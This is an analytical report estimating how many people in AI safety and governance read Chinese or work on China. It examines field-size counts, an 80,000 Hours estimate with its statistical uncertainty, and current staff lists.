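# How Many People in AI Safety and Risk Governance Read Chinese or Work on China

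## Who is counted and by what definition

People in AI safety and risk governance try to keep artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, such as people losing control of an advanced system or using one to make a biological weapon. They include engineers who study AI models, analysts who write about laws and treaties, and campaigners. China matters to all of them because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI and the Chinese government has its own rules for the technology. To follow developments there, they rely on colleagues who study China professionally and colleagues who can read Chinese documents. These are different groups, but some people belong to both.

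Nobody appears to have published a census of the people in AI safety and risk governance who read Chinese or of those who work on China. The best-known estimate, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours' guide *China-related AI safety and governance*, is that fewer than 100 people worldwide work full-time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. That group is close to "people in the field who work on China" but not identical, since someone can study Chinese AI policy full-time without trying to improve coordination. There seems to be no published estimate, even a rough one, of how many people in the field read Chinese. One extra survey question about this would help a good deal. The background questions in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, cover research area, education and years of experience.

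### The organizations

In this report, "AI-risk organization" means an organization, or a distinct team within a larger one, whose main work is reducing catastrophic risks from AI through technical research, policy or advocacy.

Technical research groups work on the AI systems themselves. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to keep a model from doing harm even if nobody can be sure of its intentions. Governance institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), write about regulation, standards and international agreements. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* places the institute's work "at the intersection of AI policy and national security". Advocacy groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for limits on AI development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the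 most advanced models, also employ safety teams, and the count includes only those teams rather than the whole companies. Several governments have set up institutes or offices that test or regulate advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

Most, but not all, China specialists work at governance institutes. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report on a Shanghai AI conference, describes Kristy Loke, a research fellow at MATS, as studying China's AI governance. MATS is a training program known mainly for technical safety research, so a count that left out technical organizations would miss Loke.

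### Two traits

A person is China-focused if they spend most of their working time on China, and a Chinese reader if they can read Chinese policy or technical documents without translation. A person can meet either definition without meeting the other.

Reading Chinese and working on China are separate traits in AI policy, though they may have nearly coincided for an older generation of China scholars. 80,000 Hours calls Mandarin "helpful", but not required, for a China analyst at an American or British think tank. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) chose many English sources for the *China x AI Reference List*, an introduction to Chinese AI policy, because they expected that most of their audience would not read Chinese easily. They also warned that machine translation is useful but imperfect. People who don't read Chinese can miss quite basic information. According to the essay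 *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, they sometimes assume that nobody in China discusses risks from AI, although Chinese researchers discuss them a good deal.

Public biographies are the main evidence of whether someone reads Chinese or works on China, but few settle both questions. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large American foreign policy think tank, is an easy case. On his website, he describes research on AI "with a focus on China" and writes, "I read, write and speak Mandarin Chinese." In a podcast interview, *Matt Sheehan on China's AI policies*, he said he had worked "almost exclusively" on AI issues in China since 2017.

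The Institute for Security and Technology's page on Karson Elmgren is more typical. It describes him as a senior researcher at IAPS, "where he focuses on China", and does not mention language. Elmgren may read Chinese very well. People do not write "I cannot read Chinese" in a professional biography, so the cell for China specialists who don't read the language can never be filled with certainty from public sources.

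People who read Chinese but don't work on China are harder to find because they have less reason to mention the language. The closest example is Shaun Ee. According to his Federation of American Scientists biography, he is a manager at IAPS working on policy and standards for advanced AI, speaks Mandarin, and holds a master's degree from Peking University. Speaking Mandarin doesn't prove that he reads Chinese, but the degree makes it likely. Zhonghao He's CV (2024) has better evidence of literacy because it lists translating technical AI safety work into Chinese, but other entries concern China, so it is unclear which row He belongs in.

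| | Chinese reader | Not a Chinese reader, or language not stated |
|---|---|---|
| **China-focused** | Matt Sheehan: states both traits | Karson Elmgren: states a China focus, no mention of language |
| **Not China-focused** | Shaun Ee, while at IAPS: worked on AI policy and standards, "speaks Mandarin" (reading not stated) | Probably most of the field; no biography states it outright |

Only the top left cell rests on a full statement by the person concerned.

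Even when a biography mentions language, the wording can leave it unclear whether the person reads Chinese. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy, rates his Mandarin on an Oxford profile as "estimated C1", the second-highest of six levels on the standard European scale. His page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes him as "professionally fluent in Mandarin". Both descriptions suggest that he can read a policy document. "Speaks Mandarin" is weaker evidence, since many people grow up speaking Chinese at home and never learn to read a ministry's regulations.

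"Most of one's working time" is also hard to apply. IAPS's page on Clarissa Koh lists international AI governance and the AI landscape in China as subjects, but not how Koh's time is split between them. IAPS's page on Oliver Guest places Guest in the "international governance and China team" and mentions a degree in modern languages without naming the languages. A count based on biographies can classify people like Elmgren as China-focused with some confidence, but the uncertainty about Koh and Guest should be shown as a range.

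Biographies also go out of date. Lawfare's biography of Shaun Ee, evidently the later one, describes him as a consultant who used to work at IAPS and omits the sentence about Mandarin. A count based on the Federation's page would include him as an IAPS employee who speaks Chinese, while a count based on Lawfare's would leave him out.

### The choices that change the answer

The base-case estimates below count people rather than full-time equivalents. They include all staff, not only researchers, at Western organizations whose main work is AI risk, and exclude affiliates and visiting fellows. Each of these choices could reasonably be reversed, and a couple of them change the result a lot.

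Estimates of the field's size may count people or full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time job's worth of work, so two people working half time make one FTE. Writers on the field tend to use the two units interchangeably. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives an estimate of 400 FTE and, a few lines later, restates it as 400 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, lists a number of FTEs for each of more than 100 organizations. Each number is what the post calls "an intuitive guess", made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, so the figures are probably closer to rough headcounts than to measured working time.

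Confusing headcount with full-time equivalents (FTEs) may matter little in a field where most people work full-time, but it can matter more for China work, which people often combine with other subjects. If five researchers each spend one day a week on China, together they supply one FTE of China work, yet none of them is China-focused. The base case counts people because staff pages list people but not their hours.

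A count can cover only researchers or all staff, and some of the relevant work isn't research. Ee led IAPS's engagement with policymakers and industry, and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, supports meetings between senior Chinese and Western AI scientists. Counting all staff includes such people, but it also adds accountants and event organizers, which lowers the share who work on China without changing the number. If an organization has 100 staff, 60 of them researchers, and its only China-focused staff are six of the researchers, those six are 6% of staff or 10% of researchers. Applying the 10% to all 100 staff would wrongly give ten people.

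**Employees or affiliates.** Many people who work on China and AI hold several titles at once. In 2024 the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* introduced Brian Tse as chief executive of Concordia AI and a policy affiliate at GovAI. Emmie Hine, a contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, a policy fellow at Yale and an affiliate of Concordia AI. Saad Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum and is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the initiative's page on him. Adding up every organization's list, with affiliates included, would produce seven entries for these three people.

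Fellowships can also lead to double counting. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Ben Carroll, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, as a senior fellow, so he could appear in both organizations' totals. DigiChina's page on Kristy Loke lists a GovAI fellowship and affiliations with two other organizations before MATS.

The base case therefore counts each person once, under their employer, so it misses Julia Chen and presumably others who work independently. Chen is a consultant who advises on Chinese AI governance, has "advanced Mandarin", and spent six years in Beijing, including time at Concordia AI, but is not on any organization's staff page.

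The count of people working on China depends heavily on whether it includes Chinese organizations or only Western ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode with Tse, describes Concordia AI as based in Beijing and as one of China's safety research institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes Concordia AI, three other Chinese organizations and a research group at Peking University, with about 45 FTEs in total. That is a small part of the whole field, but large compared with an estimate of fewer than 100 people working on China.

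Whether someone is China-focused depends on what they study, not where they work. An analyst at Concordia AI who writes about Chinese regulation is China-focused, but a researcher in Beijing who studies how to align language models is not. Adding the Chinese organizations would therefore raise the number of Chinese readers by nearly their whole staff, and the number of China-focused people by less. The base case excludes these organizations because the more useful question is how well the field outside China can follow what happens inside it, and including people who simply use Chinese as their office language would obscure the answer.

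The count depends on whether it includes only AI-risk organizations or also think tanks that cover many subjects. Much of the best-known English-language work on Chinese AI comes from such think tanks, including Carnegie and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also translates Chinese AI documents. 80,000 Hours recommends both to would-be China analysts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists CSET but not Carnegie, which shows how little agreement there is about which organizations to count.

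The boundary sometimes separates co-authors. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by Carnegie, examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the government institutes elsewhere. The base case includes Elmgren and Guest, who are from IAPS, but not Singer, who is from Carnegie. It also, awkwardly, excludes Sheehan, the clearest example of both traits. The wider count is better for estimating how many people can explain Chinese AI policy to a Western audience, and the narrow one is better for asking what AI-risk organizations can do with their own staff.

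### The basic formula

With the population fixed, the estimate is a single multiplication:

number of China-focused staff = total staff × share of staff who are China-focused

The total and the share have to describe the same population. A share from a list that includes affiliates should not be applied to a total that excludes them, nor a share from governance institutes to a total that includes technical groups, where China specialists are rare. A hypothetical field with 500 governance staff, 6% of them China-focused, and 500 technical staff, 0.4% of them China-focused, has 30 plus 2, or 32, China-focused people. Applying the governance share to all 1,000 staff would give 60.

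The share is also more sensitive to error than the total, because it rests on so few people. If a sample of 40 staff contains two China specialists, the share is 5%. Finding a third among the 40, perhaps someone whose biography was out of date, raises the share to 7.5% and the final estimate by half. The total would have to omit a third of the field to be wrong by the same proportion.

The same multiplication works for Chinese readers, with the share who read Chinese in place of the share who focus on China. The two results cannot simply be added, since people with both traits would count twice:

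people with at least one trait = China-focused staff + Chinese readers − people with both

Unreported Chinese reading ability lowers this combined number only when the person doesn't work on China. If Elmgren reads Chinese but no biography mentions it, a counter omits him from both the readers and the people with both traits. The two omissions cancel, and he is still counted for his work on China.

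## The total staff of AI-risk organizations

The most detailed count of people working on AI risk is Stephen McAleese's September 2025 post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work such as advocacy. The figure for December 2026 is probably nearer 1,400, and anything from 1,000 to 2,400 is plausible. The range is wide because the 2025 count is a set of guesses, readers found errors in both directions, and the field has kept growing.

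### How McAleese built the estimate

McAleese began with two lists, one of technical organizations and one of all the others. He found organizations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited each organization's website himself. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data. McAleese then guessed the number of FTEs at each organization, as described earlier.

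The technical list has 70 organizations and 629 FTEs. Three of them, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had closed by 2025, which leaves 67 active organizations with 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, which brings the total to 1,104 FTEs.

More than half of the technical organizations have five FTEs or fewer, and several are one person. The largest body is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, followed by the European AI Office with 50 and Anthropic and GovAI with 40 each. Misjudging the size of one of these large organizations can change the total by several percent, while missing a small research group hardly changes it.

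McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted the data best, with the number of organizations rising 24% a year and the number of FTEs 21%. For non-technical work a straight line fitted well, and McAleese put the growth at approximately 30% a year. (A straight line has no constant percentage rate, so the 30% must be some kind of average.)

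These growth rates are probably too low, because the model assumes every organization has had its 2025 staff since it was founded, which would inflate the early figures. For example, Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 technical safety FTEs in the table, so the model counts 30 there in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere in 2015, while the model estimates about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

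Comparing the 2025 estimate with McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs avoids this problem but introduces another. By this comparison, technical staff doubled in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical staff grew fivefold, or about 70% a year.

The fivefold figure probably overstates the growth. Some of the growth is certainly real, because organizations that began in 2023 or later, such as the European AI Office and PauseAI, account for 195 of the non-technical FTEs. But about 300 are at organizations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 100 in the whole non-technical field. Some of those organizations have grown, and some of the difference comes from more generous counting. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, went from four people in the 2022 estimate to 25 in the 2025 one.

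McAleese offers one independent sign of growth in governance research. The number of researchers who tagged their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Anyone can choose the tag, including people who study privacy or copyright, so the increase is much better evidence of growing interest than of how many people AI-risk organizations employ.

### Errors that readers found

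The comments on the post are useful because several came from people who work at the organizations in the tables. The simplest error was a duplicate entry for Apart Research, which runs research hackathons. The first version listed it once with 10 FTEs and again with 40. McAleese replaced the two entries with a single one of 30, and the total for active technical organizations fell from 620 to 604.

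Another reader, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, thought the post underestimated the field because much safety research happens in organizations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations, especially university departments. McAleese agreed that the post estimates only how many people work at AI safety organizations. This matters little here because the base case also covers only staff of AI-risk organizations. The researcher also pointed out that the post left out many Chinese research groups, but that doesn't affect the base case.

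The numbers for individual organizations are a more serious problem. The CHAI researcher put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, against 10 in the table. When a surprised reader asked about the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese said he had relied partly on the companies' research agendas and publications. He had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He accepted that he might be underestimating both companies, since they had grown quickly and might have many staff who work on safety some of the time. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

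The counts for non-technical organizations, by contrast, seem too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on subjects relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. The rest studied ethics, the humanities and other aspects of AI. The researcher expected similar overcounting at other broad organizations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese accepted that some of the guesses might be too high.

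These corrections almost cancel out in the total. CHAI, Google DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre have 65 FTEs between them in the tables and about 64 (18, 40 and 6) with the readers' figures. The corrections change the split more, adding 18 technical staff and removing 19 non-technical staff. Three organizations are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that the total of 1,100 may be more accurate than its division into 600 and 500.

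The published table of non-technical organizations does not include IAPS, which employs Elmgren, Guest and Koh. The table is an older version with 45 organizations and 489 FTEs, so IAPS could be one of the four that McAleese added later. However, those four raised the total by only 11 FTEs, so IAPS is unlikely to be among them unless other entries were reduced at the same time. Leaving out an institute with a China team makes little difference to a total of 500, but a large difference to a count of China specialists that may be only a few dozen.

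### Whether the total is 50–100% too low

One reader guessed that McAleese's 2025 figure was 50–100% too low, based on how much his 2025 post revised the estimates for past years in his 2022 post. The revisions always went up. For example, the 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, and the 2025 post put it at over 100. A natural explanation is that McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years. If so, there must be others in 2025 whom he hasn't discovered yet.

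Applying that correction to the whole field gives between 1,650 and 2,200 FTEs, but the reader's evidence concerned only technical researchers. If only the technical figure is too low, it rises from 604 to between 900 and 1,200, and the total rises to between 1,400 and 1,700.

McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. The 2025 post includes more organizations, which supports the reader's argument, and it uses a different model. The 2022 model had each organization grow steadily from one FTE, whereas the 2025 model uses each organization's current size for every year. An organization that began in 2015 and has 10 FTEs in 2025 now counts as 10 people in 2015 instead of one. This raises the figures for 2016 even if no new researchers are found, so the 2016 revision is poor evidence of how many people are missing from the count today.

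The figures for 2022 are a better test because organizations had less time to change size. The technical organizations in the 2025 table that already existed in 2022 had 386 FTEs in 2025, 29% more than McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300. Most of them have presumably grown since 2022, so they employed fewer than 386 then, and the real revision is smaller than 29%.

However, McAleese's 300 included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 tables include very few such people. Without them, his total is about 220, and the 2025 figure of 386 is 75% higher, although part of this difference is again growth since 2022. The test also can't detect organizations that are missing from both posts. An undercount of 50% among technical staff is possible, but 100% looks too high.

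### What has changed since September 2025

There seems to be no organization-by-organization count for 2026, so this estimate extrapolates from the 2025 total. Fifteen months of growth at McAleese's rates would take technical staff from 604 to about 770 and non-technical staff from 500 to about 690. The total would be roughly 1,460, a third more than in September 2025. The totals of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply faster growth of 40% a year, which would bring the total to nearly 1,700.

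There are enough newcomers for the field to grow quickly. Technical fellowships such as MATS were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the field's total staff in McAleese's count. Far fewer will have found jobs in the field, because many fellows are junior, some take more than one fellowship, and organizations complain of having too few senior researchers to supervise them.

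The number of safety staff at AI companies is the hardest part of the total to update. In the March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and described the column's estimate of company staffing as rough. Large airliners carry roughly 250 to 400 passengers, so the comparison suggests a few hundred people. McAleese's tables list 90 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and another 20 in governance at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

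If the companies had 300 such people, McAleese's total would rise by about 190, or 17%. But Olson also discusses AI systems' errors and their effects on mental health, and a count of people working on catastrophic risks would exclude most of the staff who handle those problems. The column makes it likelier that 110 is too low, but doesn't show by how much.

The companies' total headcounts don't show how many people work on safety either, and they change too fast to be a reliable guide. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to *Anthropic* (Palazzolo 2026), an organization chart with a short profile of the company. If 2% of them worked on catastrophic risks, that would be 60 people, and 5% would be 150. Both percentages are invented, and the total gives no basis for choosing between them.

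OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarized in March. Most of the new staff were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI's technical safety staff grew at the same rate, it would go from 15 FTEs to about 27, but hiring plans like these are no evidence that safety teams grow in proportion.

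### Two totals for two questions

Most China specialists at AI-risk organizations work on governance, so the number of China-focused staff depends mainly on the non-technical total. The hypothetical shares used earlier were 6% of governance staff and 0.4% of technical staff. At those rates, doubling the non-technical total from 500 to 1,000 would add 30 China-focused people, while doubling the technical total from 600 to 1,200 would add only two or three.

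People usually learn to read Chinese at home, at school or at university rather than for a job in AI policy, so there is no reason to expect Chinese readers to be concentrated in governance as China specialists are. The technical workforce is larger, so it probably contains more of them. If 10% of both groups read Chinese, again a made-up figure, there would be 60 readers among 600 technical staff and 50 among 500 non-technical staff. Undercounting technical staff would therefore substantially lower the estimate of Chinese readers, though it barely affects the number of China specialists.

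For this reason, the calculations below need separate ranges for technical and non-technical staff. The totals must also match the base case, which excludes about 45 FTEs at Chinese organizations (10 of them technical) and 20 at CSET. McAleese's tables include both groups. Removing them leaves 594 technical and 445 non-technical FTEs for September 2025.

| Staff of Western AI-risk organizations | Low | Central | High |
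|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 600 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Non-technical | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |

The low figures include no growth since September 2025. For non-technical staff, they also include only a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's staff and leave out the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study other effects of AI. The central figures use the readers' corrections for CHAI, Google DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre, then add fifteen months of growth at McAleese's rates.

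The high figures include the same growth and assume that the true numbers in September 2025 were double McAleese's estimate for technical staff and 1.5 times the estimate for non-technical staff. Both assumptions are deliberately generous. The central figure for technical staff is more likely to be too low than too high, because it corrects only the undercounts that readers noticed.

All the figures are rounded, and the range is a judgment, not a statistical interval. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people ...* reports that 80,000 Hours, which had earlier estimated 400 people, was 90% confident that the number was between 200 and 1,000, or half to two and a half times the estimate. Applying the same proportions to 1,400 would give 700 to 3,500. A list of more than 100 organizations justifies a somewhat narrower range. Even with no growth since McAleese's count, a total as low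 as 700 would mean that McAleese had overcounted badly.

80,000 Hours also estimated that around 800 more people worked in "complementary roles", but was highly uncertain about this. Including them would have tripled its figure from 400 to 1,200. The choice of whom to count can therefore change the total more than any of the errors in McAleese's tables. A share of China specialists or Chinese readers taken from staff pages should be applied only to the kinds of staff those pages list.

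## The 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 100 people

80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10% of them were actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West. It multiplied these two guesses to get its figure of fewer than 100 people.

The guess of 1,000 is based on little evidence. 80,000 Hours concluded from the number of employees at technical safety organizations that there were probably a few hundred full-time technical researchers. It expected AI governance to be a larger field, because that field includes people who make policy as well as those who study it, and set the upper limit at 1,000.

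The only evidence the authors give for the 10% is in a footnote. In October 2021 they counted 60 people, including affiliates and research fellows, at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with universities, charities and media organizations. Three of the 60 worked on China-related topics.

### From "less than 100" to "around 100"

80,000 Hours arrived at "less than 100 people", then wrote in the next paragraph that "only around 100 people" did this work full-time. The first figure is a ceiling, so the true number could be 20 or 60. The guesses behind it support an estimate of around 100 only if both are at their upper limits, with 1,000 people in governance and 10% of them working on coordination with China.

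The sample points to a lower number. Three in 60 is 5%, and 5% of 1,000, the upper estimate of the field's size, is 50. If governance had 500 people, McAleese's later total for non-technical staff, the same share would give 25.

Rounding up to 100 doesn't undermine the guide's argument that so few people do this work that one more would matter, since a smaller number would support it even more. But about 50 is a better starting point than 100 for estimating how many such people there were in 2021.

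The multiplication also leaves out technical researchers, although the conclusion covers both safety and governance. This barely changes the estimate, because few technical researchers specialize in China.

### Whether the field had 1,000 people

80,000 Hours later made a more careful and much smaller estimate of the size of the governance field. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people ...*, from January 2023, Hilton tried three methods. Estimating the number of relevant staff at each organization in the AI Watch database gave an average of 151 FTEs in governance and strategy. Adapting an estimate by Gavin Leech gave 100, and adapting McAleese's earlier figures gave 81. Hilton combined the three using their geometric mean, which is about 107.

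Taking five percent of Hilton's 107, which gives about five people, would mix two definitions. Hilton counted only time spent directly on existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, while the China guide counted everyone in AI governance. The 60 people at GovAI and the Partnership on AI would make up more than half of Hilton's worldwide total, so presumably many of them did not meet Hilton's definition.

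80,000 Hours' more recent *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a larger figure for the whole field, estimating that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. If that means 3,000 people and a third of them work on governance, the governance field has already reached the guide's limit of 1,000.

### What three people in 60 can show

Even if the 60 people were a random sample of everyone in AI governance, chance would affect the result, since another random 60 might include one China specialist or six. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method used to calculate it produces a range containing the true share for about 95% of random samples.

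The simplest method works badly for such a small count. It takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. For 3 in 60, this gives a range from −0.5% to 10.5%, but a share can't be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It consists of every true share *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 5%, with the standard error worked out from *p* itself:

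|0.05 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 60)

The smallest value of *p* that satisfies this is about 1.7%, and the largest is about 13.7%. The table turns these shares into people.

| People in AI governance | 1.7% (low end) | 5% (observed) | 10% (the guide's limit) | 13.7% (high end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 50 | 100 | 137 |

The sample therefore doesn't establish that the share was below 10%. If it was exactly 10%, a random sample of 60 would still include three or fewer China specialists about one time in seven. The sample doesn't rule out a share as low as 2% either, since a random 60 would then include three or more about one time in eight. The 10% used in the estimate was a sensible allowance for error, at twice the observed share.

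### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the authors chose their two organizations by hand. They described the organizations as "prominent", which is no reason to expect them to be typical.

The organizations also differed in how much they focused on China. GovAI had a strong interest in it. Its annual report for 2020 includes "AI and China" as a topic, and that year GovAI published a syllabus on the subject by Jeffrey Ding, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Brian Tse and Chris Byrd. The Partnership on AI had other priorities. Its annual report, *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), covers misinformation, the effect of AI on jobs, fairness in algorithms, documentation for machine learning systems, and one team's work on publishing AI research responsibly. It mentions China only as one of the places where the Partnership has member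 organizations.

The source does not give separate counts for the two organizations. If each had 30 people and all three China specialists were at GovAI, the shares would be 10% and 0%, and the 5% average would describe neither organization. Adding a third organization of the same size could easily have moved the result to 3% or 8%.

Colleagues also tend to resemble each other, because the same managers hired them for the same program of work. A sample of 60 people from two organizations is therefore less informative than 60 people picked separately from the whole field. If it were only as informative as 30 people picked that way, a number made up for illustration, the Wilson interval would widen to about 1% to 19%, or roughly 12 to 190 people in a field of 1,000.

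At the end of 2020, GovAI had a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Many affiliates had jobs elsewhere. Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot were at CSET, for example, and Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI. Some affiliates worked on China. GovAI's annual report for 2021 lists its affiliates' publications, including a CSET study of US visa restrictions on Chinese students that Zwetsloot co-wrote.

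It is unclear whether any of the three China specialists in the sample was an affiliate, which could greatly change the share of actual staff working on China. With 20 affiliates among the 60 people, for example, that share would be 7.5% (3 in 40) if none of the specialists was an affiliate, but 2.5% (1 in 40) if two were.

Neither organization specializes in China. Groups that do, such as Stanford University's DigiChina project, may be small, but a large part of their staff works on the subject. If a field of 1,000 people included 20 at specialist groups, all working on China, and 5% of the other 980 also worked on China, the total would be 69. An estimate that applied the 5% rate to the whole field, based on a sample without any specialist group, would be 50, which is 19 too few.

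That omission makes the estimate too low, while the choice of GovAI, with its interest in China, probably makes it too high. In the guide, 80,000 Hours was uncertain how much capacity GovAI and three similar research groups had for full-time staff focused on China, which suggests that such jobs were rare and that GovAI may have been unusual. The published count provides no good way to tell which error is larger.

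The estimate is supposed to cover the whole world, including China. The current guide recommends eight Chinese think tanks and university centers that do AI-related work, and adds that these institutions "have thousands of members". Most of those members surely don't work on AI governance. But if a few hundred do, they would make up a large part of a worldwide total of under 1,000, and a share based on two Western organizations might not apply to them.

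### Studying China and improving coordination

The authors counted people who worked on "China-related topics" but drew a conclusion about people who worked to improve coordination. Plenty of research on China has another purpose. In April 2021 Ding, then at GovAI, published an article on China's growing influence in the organizations that set international digital standards. According to GovAI's summary, it highlights areas where the United States "can preserve its interests in cyberspace". The topic is China-related, but the article's aim, at least in the summary, is to protect one country's interests.

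In its career advice, 80,000 Hours expects long-term research groups to leave more room for work on international coordination than national security think tanks, where policymakers may want help gaining an advantage over China.

Conversely, some people help coordination without studying China. The guide recommends research on how AI systems, and the people and institutions behind them, can cooperate. Someone who finds better ways for rivals to reach agreements might help the United States and China a good deal while knowing little about either.

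The count also doesn't measure how much time the three people spent on China, although the conclusion is about full-time work. Ding, who may or may not have been one of the three, also published papers in 2021 on what makes an asset strategic, how general technologies such as electricity change warfare, and the rise and fall of great powers. A researcher with those publications could work on China-related topics without spending most of the year on them.

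If half of the people who study China aim to improve coordination, the estimate for a field of 1,000 falls from 50 people to 25. The footnote is more useful than the headline figure for estimating how many people in the field are China-focused, because "working on China-related topics" is close to this report's definition of China-focused, except that it sets no minimum for working time.

### A count from 2021 in a guide from 2026

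80,000 Hours first published its guide *China-related AI safety and governance paths* in 2022 and updated it in February 2026. Much of the material about China is new. The current version discusses a Chinese AI governance framework from 2025, a dialogue on AI safety in Shanghai the same year, and the K visa, which China launched in October 2025 to attract foreign scientists and engineers. The list of Chinese think tanks is now dated 2026 instead of 2021.

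However, the estimate and its footnote are identical in both versions. Readers could miss the phrase "as of 2021" because the sentence around it is in the present tense and the rest of the page looks current. Someone who quotes "fewer than 100" in December 2026 is relying on a five-year-old count of 60 people.

80,000 Hours called its total for AI governance a "best guess", described all its numbers as "rough figures" and warned that the field was evolving quickly. The guide's review status is "Based on a shallow investigation".

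The 5% share can still provide a rough starting point for today. If it holds for the central estimate of 600 non-technical staff at Western AI-risk organizations, 30 of them work on China. The estimate ranges from 7 to 123 if we combine the ends of the Wilson interval with the low and high staff totals of 400 and 900. That range is too wide to be much use, and it still assumes that the share is the same in 2026 as it was in 2021.

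## Counting China-focused staff from public staff lists

The most direct test of the 5% share is to repeat the 2021 count with current staff lists. In late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 staff and 26 affiliates, and Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page listed 31 staff. The total of 117 is nearly twice as many people as 80,000 Hours counted. Public descriptions connect only two of them (1.7%) with current work on China.

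Adding ten more organizations brings the number to 26 people, 11 of whom clearly focus on China. Only three of those 11 are employees of Western AI-risk organizations, the group used in the base case. The true number is certainly higher, because staff lists rarely show what people work on and the count includes only a few biographies from several of the organizations.

### The 2021 sample in 2026

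The two people are Cheryl Wu and Brian Tse. Wu is a research scholar at GovAI and works on "economics of AI and US-China AI competition", according to her GovAI biography. Tse is a GovAI affiliate who runs Concordia AI in Beijing. Both would have qualified for the 2021 count. Neither description shows that either person spends most of their time on China, so the stricter rule used here gives no clear cases and two uncertain ones.

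Counting past research on China or a degree from a Chinese university would wrongly add two other people listed by GovAI. Nicole Wong researched Chinese AI governance and catastrophic risk on another fellowship before joining GovAI, but according to her GovAI biography she now co-runs its fellowship program. Kevin Wei studied at Tsinghua University as a Schwarzman Scholar, but his GovAI biography lists his current subjects as AI evaluation and governance.

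GovAI's list has 26 people in research posts, not counting managers and editors. Four of them, including Wu and Wei, have biographies that give their research subjects. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies the strategic effects of emerging technologies, and Alan Chan, who studies AI agents. For the other 22, the count relies on job titles, none of which mentions China. If two of those 22 worked on China, the result would double to four in 117, or 3.4%.

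The fall from 5% to 1.7% may be due to chance. The two counts together found five people among 177. If those five were scattered at random, three or more would land among the 60 people from 2021 about one time in five.

GovAI once had a core team of nine researchers. It now has 26 researchers and 26 people in operations, hiring, communications and similar jobs. Wu would be 4% of the researchers alone.

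The Partnership on AI is an odd choice for a sample of AI-risk organizations today. Only two of its 31 staff have "AI safety" in their job titles, while three work on AI, labor and the economy. Without the Partnership, the result is two people in 86, or 2.3%.

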